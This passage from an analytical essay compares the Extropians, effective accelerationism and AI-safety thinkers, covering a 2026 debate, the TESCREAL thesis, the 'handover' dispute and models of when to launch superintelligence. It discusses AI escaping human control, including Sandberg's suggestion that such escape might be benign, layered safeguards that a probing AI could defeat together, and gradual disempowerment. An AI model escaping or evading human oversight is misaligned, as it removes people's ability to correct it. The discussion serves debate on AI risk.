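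| What happens to people now alive | They choose to become posthuman | Technocapital leaves them behind | They may share in the future, but its success does not depend on them |

The Extropians and e/acc have very similar politics. More's "spontaneous order" is nearly the same doctrine as Verdon's preference for "bottoms up" over "top-down" control. More and Verdon could each have taken the idea separately from free-market economists such as Friedrich Hayek.

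E/acc's founders wrote that it has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate, "in contrast to transhumanism", and called the idea that transhumanism is the only moral path "awfully anthropocentric". This contrast is wrong about the Extropians, who routinely discussed uploading on their mailing list. Max More expected people to merge with their machines, and he said in 2024 that he had found errors in e/acc's contrast with transhumanism.

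The Extropians and e/acc do differ over who the posthumans will be. Max More wanted them to be existing people who had changed themselves by choice. For e/acc it is enough that someone or something carries intelligence onwards, a view already held by Moravec, whom the Extropians admired. The position that e/acc's founders presented as a break with transhumanism was one side of an old argument among transhumanists.

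They also resemble the young Yudkowsky, except that they think they have already found the purpose outside human minds that he was looking for.

### Old Extropians in the new movement

Several people connect today's accelerationists to the Extropians. Giulio Prisco, an Italian physicist, met More through the Extropians list in the late 1990s, according to Turing Church's *A conversation with Max More*. In December 2023, a few days after *Forbes* revealed Verdon's identity, Prisco endorsed e/acc in his Turing Church newsletter, in *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023). He wrote that it gave him "similar vibes" and was really about all the things the list used to discuss, including nanotechnology, uploading and space. A year later he called it a version of extropianism adapted to this decade.

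Prisco, however, objected to Land's engine of history, which is indifferent to human suffering, and asked for e/acc "with a human face". He argued that people are part of the universe, so their will is part of its will. That is true, but the same is true of a regulator's will, so appealing to the universe's will gives no reason to choose one course over another.

His testimony shows how familiar e/acc felt to an Extropian, but he came to it a year and a half after it started. He also traces the same spirit back to the Russian cosmists, who hoped that science would raise the dead, and to the Italian Futurists of the early twentieth century, who loved trains. Resemblance alone doesn't show that e/acc descends from any of these movements.

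More's own claim is limited in a similar way, because the founder of a movement has an interest in being the ancestor of a more famous one. By using the word "unacknowledged", he also concedes that the founders of e/acc had not credited him. But he knows the Extropian texts very well, and he found roots in "several Singularitarian writers" as well as in his own movement. He rejected the injunction to follow the will of the universe and still concluded that e/acc was "more right than wrong". More's *Extropic Thoughts* dates the post announcing the essay to 2 November 2024.

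The strongest candidate for a link between the two groups is Perry Metzger, a computer scientist. In May 2001 More confirmed on the Extropians list that Metzger had started it in 1991, and said that this "incredibly prolific poster" had later gone "cold turkey". Metzger kept his opinions, however, and years later CryptoCoinsNews described him as a staunch and uncompromising Extropian libertarian. The *About Us* page of Alliance for the Future, a Washington lobbying group that opposes what it calls panic about AI, names him as chairman. Verdon sits on the group's board.

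The man who started the Extropians' mailing list and Verdon, the best-known founder of e/acc, have run the Alliance for the Future together. This is the firmest personal link between the two movements. But it dates from about 2024, when e/acc was already two years old, so it is evidence that the movements became allies, not that e/acc learned from the Extropians. The Alliance's manifesto quotes Andreessen, Peter Thiel and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, but no Extropian. The Thiel quotation is a surprising choice for a group with Verdon on its board, because in it Thiel warns against the notion that technology has "a momentum or will of its own". The Alliance proposes punishing harmful uses of AI, such as fraud, and leaving the technology alone.

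Verdon may well have taken the name of his company, Extropic, from More. More's *Principles* of 2003 define "extropic" as whatever embodies or furthers extropy, and More still uses the word in the title of his newsletter. But as a physicist working on thermodynamic computers, Verdon could also have coined it from "entropy", as Bell did. The founding text names as its sources England, Fisher's theorem, the investor Balaji Srinivasan and, in a footnote on capitalism as a form of intelligence, Land.

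### Andreessen's manifesto and the politics of 2026

Most people heard of e/acc through Andreessen, who co-founded Netscape and now runs the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. In March 2023 he was still unsure whether he counted as "a full effective accelerationist". His reasons for supporting acceleration were mainly economic and political, and had little to do with thermodynamics. He thought the trouble since the 1970s had been too little change, rather than too much, as Toffler had feared in *Future Shock*. He argued that when an economy stops growing, politics becomes a fight over how to divide what there is. He also blamed the precautionary principle for giving moral credit to people who obstruct progress, as More had in 2004.

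Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" that October. He wrote that there is no material problem "that cannot be solved with more technology", and called deaths that a delayed AI would have prevented "a form of murder". His argument, like Yudkowsky's early one from the daily death toll, leaves out the people AI might kill.

The manifesto names its sources more openly than the *Notes*. Andreessen credits Land with the "techno-capital machine" and Kurzweil with the law of accelerating returns, under which each technical advance speeds up the next. His closing list of "patron saints" includes Beff Jezos, bayeslord, Land, Kurzweil and Hayek. He also borrows from Marinetti, the founder of Italian Futurism. Max More is not on the list, but Kevin Kelly, who had adopted More's Proactionary Principle, is. Some Extropian ideas could have reached Andreessen through Kelly or Kurzweil, but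 both are popular authors with many other ideas, and he does not say which ones he took.

E/acc never became an organisation. The activist Malcolm Collins told Dodds that he looked for allies in it but found no conferences, meetings or foundations. Members put the label in their online profiles, and in November 2023 some of them danced under a banner that read "ACCELERATE OR DIE". Many had no interest in the theory. Nick Davidov, an investor, told Dodds that for him e/acc was about solving the problems at hand. The founders said they supported work on making AI reliable and objected only to letting fear direct it.

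By 2026 the label mattered less than the money behind similar views. RealClearBooks' *Superhuman Fantasies* (2026) still describes e/acc as gaining ground among technologists and the new right, with a programme of deregulating AI, nuclear power and nanotechnology. Noys thinks accelerationism has faded as a cultural movement but survives in "the upper levels of the corporate world". Fortune reported in August 2025 that Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were backing Leading the Future, a political fund that supports candidates friendly to the AI industry. In the 2026 campaign it spent against a rival fund that Anthropic had given money to. Both funds accept some safeguards and disagree mainly over whether a federal standard should override state laws, a narrower dispute than the slogans of 2023 would suggest.

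### How much is descent?

Some members of today's acceleration camp, including More, Prisco and Metzger, were Extropians themselves. The evidence that e/acc itself descends directly from the Extropians is weak. No known founder came from the Extropian list, and the founding text cites no Extropian. The two movements share many ideas, but both could have taken most of them from Hayek, Kurzweil and science fiction. The philosopher Émile Torres told Dodds that the quarrel between e/acc and effective altruism is "a family dispute". That may describe the ideas fairly, but it doesn't show who got them from whom. Old Extropians have endorsed e/acc, but they recognised the movement and joined it, or claimed it, after it had become well known.

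A much better documented influence came through the founders' opponents. Verdon said he wanted to rescue talented friends who had grown depressed from reading LessWrong and Yudkowsky, and Bostrom had alarmed bayeslord. Yudkowsky and Bostrom had both argued about the Singularity with More and Hanson in 1998. Without the Extropians, Verdon could still have read England and Land and admired capitalism, but he would have had no LessWrong to argue with, and the effective altruists he parodied would probably have cared much less about AI.

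The case for direct descent would be considerably stronger if someone found a message or reading list from before 2022 in which one of the four founders discusses More's writings. Verdon's remark about his transhumanist bent makes it quite possible that one exists.

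## What do the two camps still agree on?

On 9 January 2026 Max More, Natasha Vita-More, Anders Sandberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky, all regulars on the Extropians list around the turn of the century, met online to argue about AI. In her invitation, *AI and Human Change* (Vita-More, 2025), Vita-More had described them as longtime friends with different views. She complained that the public debate had narrowed to "total prohibition or unquestioned acceleration" and did not expect the four to reach a consensus.

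Near the end of the recorded discussion, Yudkowsky described the disagreement as "factual predictive differences here, not value differences", according to Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), an unsigned summary of the recording. If he is right, the two camps want the same future and disagree only about whether building AI now will bring it.

### The debate of January 2026

Max More applied his Proactionary Principle to AI, arguing that anyone adding up the dangers of building it must also count the danger of not building it. People are dying of ageing, he reasoned, and a machine with general intelligence might prevent that, so blocking it would also lead to deaths.

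Yudkowsky answered that a superintelligence built as a "black box", whose makers cannot read how it reaches its decisions, will kill everyone. When More asked whether he meant only today's language models, Yudkowsky said that any black-box method would lead to much the same result, and that watching how people handled AI had made him pessimistic even about transparent designs. Researchers are learning to read some of what happens inside a model, but he compared this to playing a game against an alien whose mind you can read while it grows smarter than you.

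Max More could not see why many AIs with different training should all turn against people, when some might settle for less or make trade-offs. Yudkowsky replied that a machine with a thousand unfriendly goals will treat you the same way as a machine with one. He said that Bill Gates wants many different things and still won't give you a billion dollars. The example is a good argument against the hope that variety alone will make machines kind. But Gates does pay people who have something he wants, so the example rules out trade only if a superintelligence would need nothing that humans can supply.

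Sandberg took a middle position. He doubted that anyone could prove a messy system perfectly safe, but thought several imperfect safeguards might be enough, like slices of Swiss cheese whose holes don't line up. If five safeguards each miss one attempt in ten, independently of each other, only one attempt in 100,000 gets past all of them. But a machine that looks for weaknesses may find one trick that beats all five, in which case their failures are no longer independent. Sandberg conceded that the safeguards would eventually fail and said the practical question was whether people could build enough layers.

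Vita-More wanted "bilateral alignment", in which people give some weight to the machines' preferences as well as their own. She argued that nobody will want to trade with you if you keep all the gains for yourself. Her Human+ AI Project, which hosted the event, adds on its page that Yudkowsky's metaphors are built on rigid goals, leave out feedback and oversight, and present a possibility as a certainty.

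She also asked Yudkowsky what he would do about countries that broke an agreement not to build AI. He imagined that the United States and China had agreed to a ban and North Korea defied it. The two powers would bomb North Korea's data centres with conventional weapons, because they feared AI more than nuclear war. According to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), whose writer puts himself in "the hardline pro-AI camp", Yudkowsky would call this a success if humanity survived, even if it took a conventional war.

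Max More thought that preventing AI everywhere would take a global authoritarian regime, which would itself be a mortal danger to human freedom. Sandberg had more faith in treaties, which he said have enormous force even when they are dull documents nobody wants to read. But he expected AI to become harder to monitor as it needed less hardware, whereas nuclear weapons require huge enrichment plants.

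Lifeboat's *ASI Risks* describes Yudkowsky and Mark Miller, a computer scientist at the Foresight Institute, as having similar long-term goals. Miller raised a related objection in a separate four-hour conversation with Yudkowsky, arguing that a pause would make a single superintelligence more likely to end up in control of everything, which he considered the greatest danger.

The four came closer together on human enhancement. Sandberg has long favoured whole brain emulation, a form of uploading, and Yudkowsky had some hope for it. He suggested that a hundred "extremely paranoid" emulated people could alter one of themselves, watch what changed, and work their way up carefully until they could solve alignment. He said that many humans start out friendly and that people can check whether making them smarter has worked, whereas getting a young AI to say the right things reveals little about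 what it will do later.

In 1999 and 2000 he had argued nearly the opposite, that an enhanced human would be no safer than a mind designed from scratch. Mindplex reports that he is still sceptical about people augmenting themselves by merging with AI. The two positions are compatible, because a person who merges with a machine nobody understands takes on its flaws.

### Superintelligence and the power of intelligence

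Both camps believe that people can build a superintelligence, but they agree only partly that it would decide humanity's future. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, argues that a superintelligence would kill everyone. Verdon, the physicist who co-founded e/acc, makes a much weaker claim about AI's importance when he calls it "one of the most potent technologies for massive good".

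In the January debate, Max More said that language models were running out of good training data, had done nothing truly novel and might not lead to superintelligence. The claim about novelty no longer held by November, when people were using AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis. But he has another reason for doubt, which he gave in 1998: even a superintelligence must wait for money, experiments and slower people. In 2025 he published essays called "Putting Brakes on the Singularity" and "The Non-Singular Singularity", so he is evidently still skeptical of a sudden break.

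Comparing the two camps with people who reject the whole subject shows more clearly how much the camps share. In *AI as Social Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi trace the subject to Vinge's essays and novels. They call it a scandal that "this dream of the ’90s is still alive and shaping debate". To them, machines that kill everyone and machines that make people into gods are two endings of the same story. The reply is that Vinge's career as a novelist is not evidence against his forecast, and that some of what he expected of machines now seems more plausible than it did.

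More and Yudkowsky also agree that intelligence is the main means of shaping the future. Each wants a better mind to work on a problem that no one has yet solved. More wants an AI to cure ageing because human scientists are too slow, and Yudkowsky wants enhanced people to solve alignment because ordinary people are not clever enough.

This approach suits problems that have a hidden answer, as ageing may, but it is less obviously right for disputes over who should decide. A brilliant mind might discover a cure for ageing without settling who gets it first, and people who disagree about that may still disagree when they are all better informed. Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, tried to address such disagreement by having the machine act only where people's improved wishes coincide, so it depends on how often those wishes would coincide.

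### Death, and who counts

More and Yudkowsky both want to end ageing and involuntary death. Yudkowsky wrote in 2000 that he was working to end them for good, and there is no sign in either account of the debate that he has changed his mind. Sharing this goal doesn't settle how much risk people should take to reach it sooner.

Nicholas Decker, an economics blogger, takes More's argument further. In *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he accepts that AI might make humanity extinct but still thinks people should worry about it less. He argues that everyone now living will otherwise die, and that developing AI is the only plausible way to prevent this. He allows that some safety is good.

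Suppose governments halt AI for twenty years, about 60 million people die each year, and a superintelligence would have saved all of them. The halt then allows 1.2 billion deaths, equal to 15 per cent of the roughly eight billion people alive today. Someone who counts only those eight billion should support the halt if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 15 percentage points. The threshold falls to 1.2 points for someone who also counts 92 billion people who might be born later.

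If both voters believe that the halt would lower the chance by 5 points, they agree on every fact, yet one should vote against the halt and the other for it. Yudkowsky's remark that the differences are factual is therefore true only at the extremes. If extinction is nearly certain without a halt, as he believes, both voters want one, and if the danger is negligible, neither does. Many people's estimates lie in between, where it matters a great deal whether unborn generations count. More's principle, which puts immediate threats before distant ones, favours the people now alive.

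### Posthumans and the stars

Both camps also think that a future without biological humans could be good. The philosopher Toby Ord, a co-founder of effective altruism who worries about AI, writes that "forever preserving humanity as it is now may also squander our legacy". Bostrom goes further, saying that permanently ruling out such a transformation might itself be an existential catastrophe, meaning a disaster from which humanity's prospects never recover. Émile Torres, a critic of both camps, quotes these passages in Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* to rebut Verdon, who wrongly supposes that his opponents are attached to humanity in its present form.

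The two camps do agree, but each attaches conditions, and a posthuman future that satisfied one thinker might horrify another. Bostrom would consider it a catastrophe if machines without consciousness replaced people. The founders of e/acc also want consciousness to spread, but they expect competition to bring that about. More's condition is that existing people choose the change for themselves.

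The same is true, more strongly, of the shared hope of settling other worlds. William MacAskill, another founder of effective altruism, writes that if people will be well off, a civilisation "twice as long or twice as large is twice as good". Verdon wants to climb the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by whether they use all the energy of their planet, star or galaxy. Both call for enormous growth, but MacAskill measures it by the size and duration of a civilisation whose people are well off, and Verdon by the energy a civilisation uses.

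The two camps' agreement about the stars is mostly verbal, because MacAskill's total depends on how good lives are, while the Kardashev scale measures only energy use. If a civilisation has *N* members whose lives are worth *v* each on average, his total is *N* × *v*. Doubling *N* doubles the total only if *v* stays the same, and if *v* is negative because most lives are miserable, doubling *N* makes matters twice as bad. This is why his sentence begins with "if". Torres suggests that using more energy might be the best way to create more value, in which case the two goals would lead to the same policy. That would hold only while life remained good, and people who fear misaligned AI fear that it would not.

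### Whether humans or their values survive

The conditions matter most in deciding what should count as success if humanity is replaced. Yudkowsky could accept successors without human bodies, but only if they cared about some of what people care about. For the founders of e/acc, it is enough that conscious intelligence continues.

Some people are more explicit, and *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes several of them. The essayist Ginevra Lily Davis has called humans "an intermediary step", like the small program that starts a computer and then gives way to the real one. Elon Musk helped found OpenAI after Larry Page accused him of favouring his own species, but he now describes the spread of superintelligence to the stars as a great success for such a "biological bootloader". Ruxandra Teslo, who had moved to San Francisco three weeks before writing, adds that this view, often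 called successionism, does not seem common.

In January, Sandberg argued for worrying less about losing control of AI. Natural selection favors only the spread of genes, he said, yet it "totally lost control" of humans, who came to care about much else. He suggested that AI might escape its makers' control in the same way and become something far richer than they intended. Yudkowsky answered that nature is "wonderful but also pretty horrifying" and that he did not want to gamble on a blind process.

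The analogy appeals to people because humans benefited when evolution lost control of them. With AI, humans would be in evolution's place, or in that of the many species they have pushed aside. Whether their successors liked the result would have no bearing on whether humans had any reason to bring it about.

Here the disagreement is about values, despite what Yudkowsky told his three old friends. Two people could know exactly what the successors would be like and still disagree about whether to welcome them. But this disagreement doesn't match the split between the two camps. Max More wants existing people to live on and become posthuman, which puts him closer to Yudkowsky than to the founders of e/acc. He still sides with the founders on whether to build advanced AI.

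### The TESCREAL thesis

Torres and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on the harms of existing AI systems, think the two camps' similarities matter more than their quarrel. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism (the movement that grew up around LessWrong), effective altruism and longtermism (the view that the far future should weigh heavily in what people do now). They argue that these ideologies form a single bundle, which started the race to build general AI. On an imagined map of ideologies five feet square, Torres places accelerationism and effective altruism about an inch apart, and both about three feet from AI ethics, which deals with harms such as biased algorithms, exploited workers and disinformation.

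Torres restated the thesis twice in the autumn of 2026. Torres (2026) argues in *AI Safety, Explained* that the original aims of AI safety were "broadly pro-extinctionist". Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002, and Torres takes it to cover anything that would prevent a universe full of digital posthumans. On this reading, failing to build the technology would also be an existential catastrophe, and an "aligned" AI would be one that delivers this utopia. Torres contrasts this with Bill Joy, who in 2000 saw many of the same dangers and called for broad moratoria on the technologies.

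In November, Torres (2026) commented on an *Economist* article about effective altruism in *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL*, describing longtermism as "just libertarian (Extropian) transhumanism plus space expansionism" on a utilitarian foundation. Torres also discussed a *New York Times* profile of Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic. According to the profile, Amodei spoke enthusiastically to a friend in 2007 about Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, and Yudkowsky also helped shape his outlook. Torres came to believe in the Singularity through the same book and later worked as a research assistant on its sequel.

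Much of this is right. The passages from Ord, Bostrom and MacAskill are real, and most of them would have pleased the Extropians. Torres is also right that the public does not expect "safe" to include the gradual replacement of the human species, so people who hope for that replacement should say they do.

However, the word "extinction" can describe two different outcomes. If everyone alive chose over several centuries to become something else, biologists might declare *Homo sapiens* extinct even though nobody had been killed. The species would also be extinct if a machine killed everyone by taking the atmosphere for its own purposes. Most people would think the difference between these outcomes matters more than what they have in common. Torres can answer that the first would never be so voluntary, since people who refused to change might find no place left for them. That worry is serious,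 but it is about coercion, and More would share it.

Bostrom's definition of existential risk is also broader than Torres allows. It covers anything that would wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth, or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. Someone who only wants her grandchildren to live ordinary human lives can fear extinction as much as any transhumanist does.

Critics of the thesis object that it lumps unlike views together. Torres places Yudkowsky, who would bomb data centres to stop superintelligence, very close to Verdon, who wants it as soon as possible. That comparison wouldn't help a legislator who has to vote on a ban. It is more useful to someone who asks what kind of future these men would choose if their machines worked, because their answers really are similar. Even the safety side is hard to treat as one doctrine. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who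 are building AI to automate work, looked for its standard argument so that they could answer it, but found no single text that united the safety community, only a central figure, Yudkowsky.

Another complaint is that the thesis amounts to judging arguments by their origins. Knowing where Amodei first met an idea helps us understand him, and may explain why he finds some hopes natural that would astonish most voters. But it doesn't help us determine whether an AI that improves itself will escape control. Torres's argument about aims is stronger without this history, because it then rests on what people such as Bostrom and MacAskill wrote about the future they want.

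The fear of AI does not depend on transhumanism either. Joy came to it while rejecting the transhumanists' goal. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues for it without taking a view on posthumans or assuming a sudden takeover. According to the paper, economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes, fight and take part. As machines become better at each of these, institutions lose that reason to look after people. A state that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, while the companies can use their growing wealth to influence the state. No single step looks like a catastrophe, and anyone who refuses to take it loses ground to competitors who take it.

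Kulveit and colleagues count the permanent loss of human influence as an existential catastrophe, although Torres describes their field's traditional purpose as bringing about a posthuman utopia.

### The dispute of November 2026

By late 2026 this had become the main dispute among the people building AI, and it divided them along different lines from the dispute over speed. Teslo uses "handoverism" for the view that humanity should survive but entrust its future to a benevolent machine. Her example is Scott Alexander, a blogger widely read in both the safety community and the AI companies. He has written that if people had built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it shared their values, he would rather let it choose its own direction and simply ask it to "arrange the world as you see fit".

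On 25 November the news site Axios reported that a similar view was common inside Anthropic. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reports that some employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. They argue that once self-driving cars are plainly safer than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive much less, and that once an AI is plainly better at curing diseases or preventing disasters, refusing to give it control becomes irrational or even wrong.

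Trusting a machine to drive a car is much easier to justify than trusting it with every other decision. People agree on what a good journey is, so they can judge the driving by comparing accident counts. They disagree about how to divide wealth or when to go to war, and no accident record can show that a machine has chosen well on those questions. A passenger can also get out of a car, while people may be unable to opt out of a machine's decisions about wealth or war.

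Leaders of rival companies objected to the whole idea. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that people should not accept "a 'handover' of society to AI", and Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had attacked the same idea in an October lecture at Harvard, published the next month as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026). According to Ball, most of the industry assumes machines will displace people from running society, because it considers this inevitable rather than good.

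Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, told an audience that he despises the "silent consensus" that AI will sideline humans, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). He pointed out that AI had so far eliminated far fewer jobs than its believers would have predicted from its abilities. He is hard to place in either camp because he wants to go on building but has no wish to become posthuman, hoping instead for "not a transhuman, but a man expanded". He admitted that he might be wrong, and that if companies run by AI began to outcompete those run by people, much of liberalism might have to be abandoned.

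Amodei replied to Axios the same day, writing that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He called letting AI govern a terrible idea, but had mixed views about letting it complete a task such as designing a cancer drug. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he wanted AI to remain subject to democratic processes and accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing what they built. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, sided with Amodei, according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026). Axios stood by its report.

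The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks. In February he had said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over", which fits his distinction if he meant cases like driving. A 2024 essay of his is harder to reconcile with it, because he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people, and deciding who gets what is a form of governing. But he offered this as only one possibility, and suggested that the machines' judgement could derive from human values.

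The blogger Connor Williams was not persuaded by Amodei's disavowal. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) thought it reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. He also cited Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community favours a handover. The estimate is a newcomer's impression, not a survey result, so it is good evidence only that the view is easy to come across.

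The distinction between tasks and government has a weakness, whatever Amodei privately thinks. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, people could hand over only tasks to AI, keep every vote and parliament, and still find after some decades that their votes no longer had any effect.

In *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long-running newsletter on AI, challenges Ball and Altman from the other side. He dislikes the prospect of a handover, but the alternatives he has seen all seem to him either worse or too unstable to last. The only exception he knows of is not building superintelligence. He therefore argues that companies promising to keep people in charge of something much smarter than people should explain how they would do it, and he thinks they have no explanation.

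People in the safety camp can also be open to building AI quickly. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, compared two plans. One came from an American entrepreneur who openly wanted his own side to dominate. Under the other, which Alexander wants to keep available, the careful companies build dangerous AI as fast as they can and use their lead to make it safe before reckless rivals catch up. Buterin found the second plan much wiser in tone but thought the two were the same in practice.

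Two questions are therefore at issue, and a person's answer to one does not settle the other.

| | People must stay in charge | A machine with good values could take charge |
|---|---|---|
| Stop building superintelligence | Joy, Mowshowitz | Yudkowsky, once somebody has solved alignment |
| Go on building it | Altman, Wang, Ball, and Amodei by his own account | Alexander, some employees of Anthropic |

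Yudkowsky's place in the table depends on his 2004 proposal, coherent extrapolated volition. He has since lost hope that anyone can build a machine to carry it out in time, but he has not said it would be wrong to let such a machine act. On that point he is closer to the Anthropic employees whose work he wants to stop than to Joy, who also wanted to stop such work.

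## Why did one movement produce both camps?

Max More and Yudkowsky came from the same mailing list and still share many of its hopes, but they disagree about whether anyone should build advanced AI now. The two sides may have judged the dangers differently, or the list may simply have attracted everyone with strong feelings about superintelligence. Its libertarian politics may have failed once a danger seemed to require government action. Money and careers may have drawn people apart, or the split may be an accident resulting from one influential writer's change of mind. Several of these explanations could be true at once, but each should have left different evidence.

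| Explanation | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Different estimates | Hopeful people gave low odds of catastrophe and fearful people gave high ones |
| Selection | Few people outside the circle came to the same fears on their own |
| Libertarian politics | The split opened when somebody proposed to use the state |
| Money and careers | People changed their views after their income or employer changed |
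| One writer's change of mind | Nobody else on the list worried about superintelligence before he did |

### What a year's delay is worth

Suppose people can switch on a superintelligence now or spend another year making it safer. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe if they go ahead now, *x* the amount by which the year's work lowers that chance, and *d* the share of the value at stake that they lose by waiting. If success counts as 1 and catastrophe as 0, going ahead is worth 1 − *p*. Waiting is worth (1 − *p* + *x*)(1 − *d*), because success becomes likelier but there is slightly less left to gain. Delay pays when

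(1 − *p* + *x*)(1 − *d*) > 1 − *p*, which is the same as *x* > (1 − *p*) × *d*/(1 − *d*).

Someone who counts only people now alive can take *d* from the death rate. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) gives a figure of 170,000 deaths a day, which is 62 million a year, or about 0.76 per cent of the 8.2 billion people alive.

| Chance of catastrophe now | Least the year must take off it | As a share of the risk |
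|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.75 percentage points | about three quarters |
| 10% | 0.69 points | about 7% |
| 50% | 0.38 points | under 1% |

With the 150,000 deaths a day that Yudkowsky cited in 2000, *d* is 0.67 per cent and the share in the top row falls to two thirds. If *p* is smaller than *d*, a year's delay would lose more lives than it saved, even if it removed the whole risk. Two people with identical values should therefore give opposite advice about delay if one puts the risk at 1 per cent and the other at 50, unless safety work is extraordinarily fast or almost useless.

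The calculation assumes above all that success would end these deaths immediately. If a superintelligence could prevent only half of them, *d* would halve, and at *p* = 1 per cent a year's delay would have to remove a little over a third of the risk to be worthwhile. The calculation also assumes that a catastrophe would kill everybody, that delay is possible, and that nothing else threatens people while they wait. Yudkowsky did not accept the last assumption in 1999, when he expected a nanotechnological war. If such a war has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone each year, then even at *p* = 50 per cent a year's delay must remove about 12 per cent of the risk.

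### Counting people who are not yet born

Someone who also counts future generations gets a very different answer. Bostrom's 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste" considered how many people could live if civilisation spread through space. Each year of delay loses an enormous number of those lives. This loss is the waste in the title, although an entry on the effective altruists' forum, *Astronomical waste*, notes that writers now usually mean the loss from extinction. But one year's loss is a tiny share of all future lives. If civilisation can last a billion years and each year is worth about the same, *d* is one in a billion. At *p* = 1 per cent, a year's delay then needs to remove only a ten-millionth of the risk to be worthwhile, and removing all of it would justify waiting almost ten million years.

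The loss from waiting is this small only if waiting is safe. If there is a one in a thousand chance each year that a war or a pandemic ends civilisation for good, *d* is at least 0.1 per cent, however long the future might have been.

In 2026 Bostrom asked what would be best for people now alive, leaving future generations aside. He compared building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. People have about 40 years left on average. If a superintelligence could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching it at once then gives a longer life expectancy than never launching it if (1 − *p*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where *p* is the probability that it kills everyone. This holds for any *p* below 97 per cent.

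Hardly anyone proposes to wait forever, so he also worked out how long to wait. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch, *m*₁ the rate after a success, and *r* the rate at which safety work shrinks the risk. The best delay in years is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or no delay at all if this comes out negative. When safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the formula gives about nine years for an initial risk of 50 per cent, eight months for 20 per cent and nothing for 5 per cent. If the work removes only 1 per cent of the risk a year, people facing a 50 per cent risk should launch immediately, because waiting gains them too little. If it removes half, they should stop after four years, because the work is nearly done.

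Bostrom's death rate makes waiting look worse than it is. To give people 40 more years on average, he assumes that 2.5 per cent die every year, but the actual figure is 0.76 per cent because much of the world is young. In the example with an initial risk of 20 per cent, the first year of work lowers the risk by two percentage points. That roughly cancels the loss from a year of deaths at his rate but easily exceeds the loss at the real one. With the real rate, the formula gives a wait of about eleven years instead of eight months, though the true figure would be somewhat lower because the people now alive will age.

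In his more detailed models, most of the value of a pause comes near the end of development. Once researchers have the actual system, they can test it directly and use it to speed up their own work, so a few months may then achieve more than years of preparation. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also warns that a pause could shift work to military programmes or less scrupulous countries, let unused computing power accumulate and cause a sudden leap afterwards, or turn from a short moratorium into a permanent ban.

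Bostrom may still care about future generations. In the version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* posted for online discussion, he explained that he had meant to analyse their interests too but left them out for length. A reply under that version defends the paper but declines to endorse its narrow standpoint all things considered. Together, the 2003 and 2026 papers show that the same author, without changing his mind about any facts, can justify waiting for millions of years or only a few, depending on whose interests he counts.

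Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, had already found that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that people who care mainly about their own survival should accept a higher risk. Binder also concluded that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the danger, because builders who would never gamble at 40 per cent might go ahead if a new technique cut the risk to 20 per cent.

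### What the two sides estimated

The best evidence that estimates matter more than values comes from recent debates. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used language models to analyse what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI from 2018 to March 2026. It compared 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with 106 pessimistic ones to find the premises on which each pair conflicted. Of the conflicts that did not follow from another conflict, 40 per cent concerned cause and effect, 26 per cent concerned forecasts and only 11 per cent concerned values. For instance, neither of the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy would accept extinction, but LeCun expects machines to improve gradually enough for countermeasures to keep up, while Yampolskiy thinks a fatal failure leaves no second chance.

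The method recovers many unstated premises, but it can find only conflicts that bear on what the speakers said. Two guests who never discuss how to weigh the unborn against the living will not appear to disagree about it. Most of the guests also had nothing to do with the Extropians, and the Extropians' own estimates do not fit the simple version of this explanation. In 1999 Yudkowsky said it was a coin flip how the Powers would treat humanity, yet he wanted to build them as fast as possible. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, reported that Ray Kurzweil, the most famous optimist, gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through" the dangers of the new technologies. That allows for a risk of almost 50 per cent. Even if the risk were 40 per cent, a year's delay would have to remove only about 1 per cent of that risk to be worthwhile.

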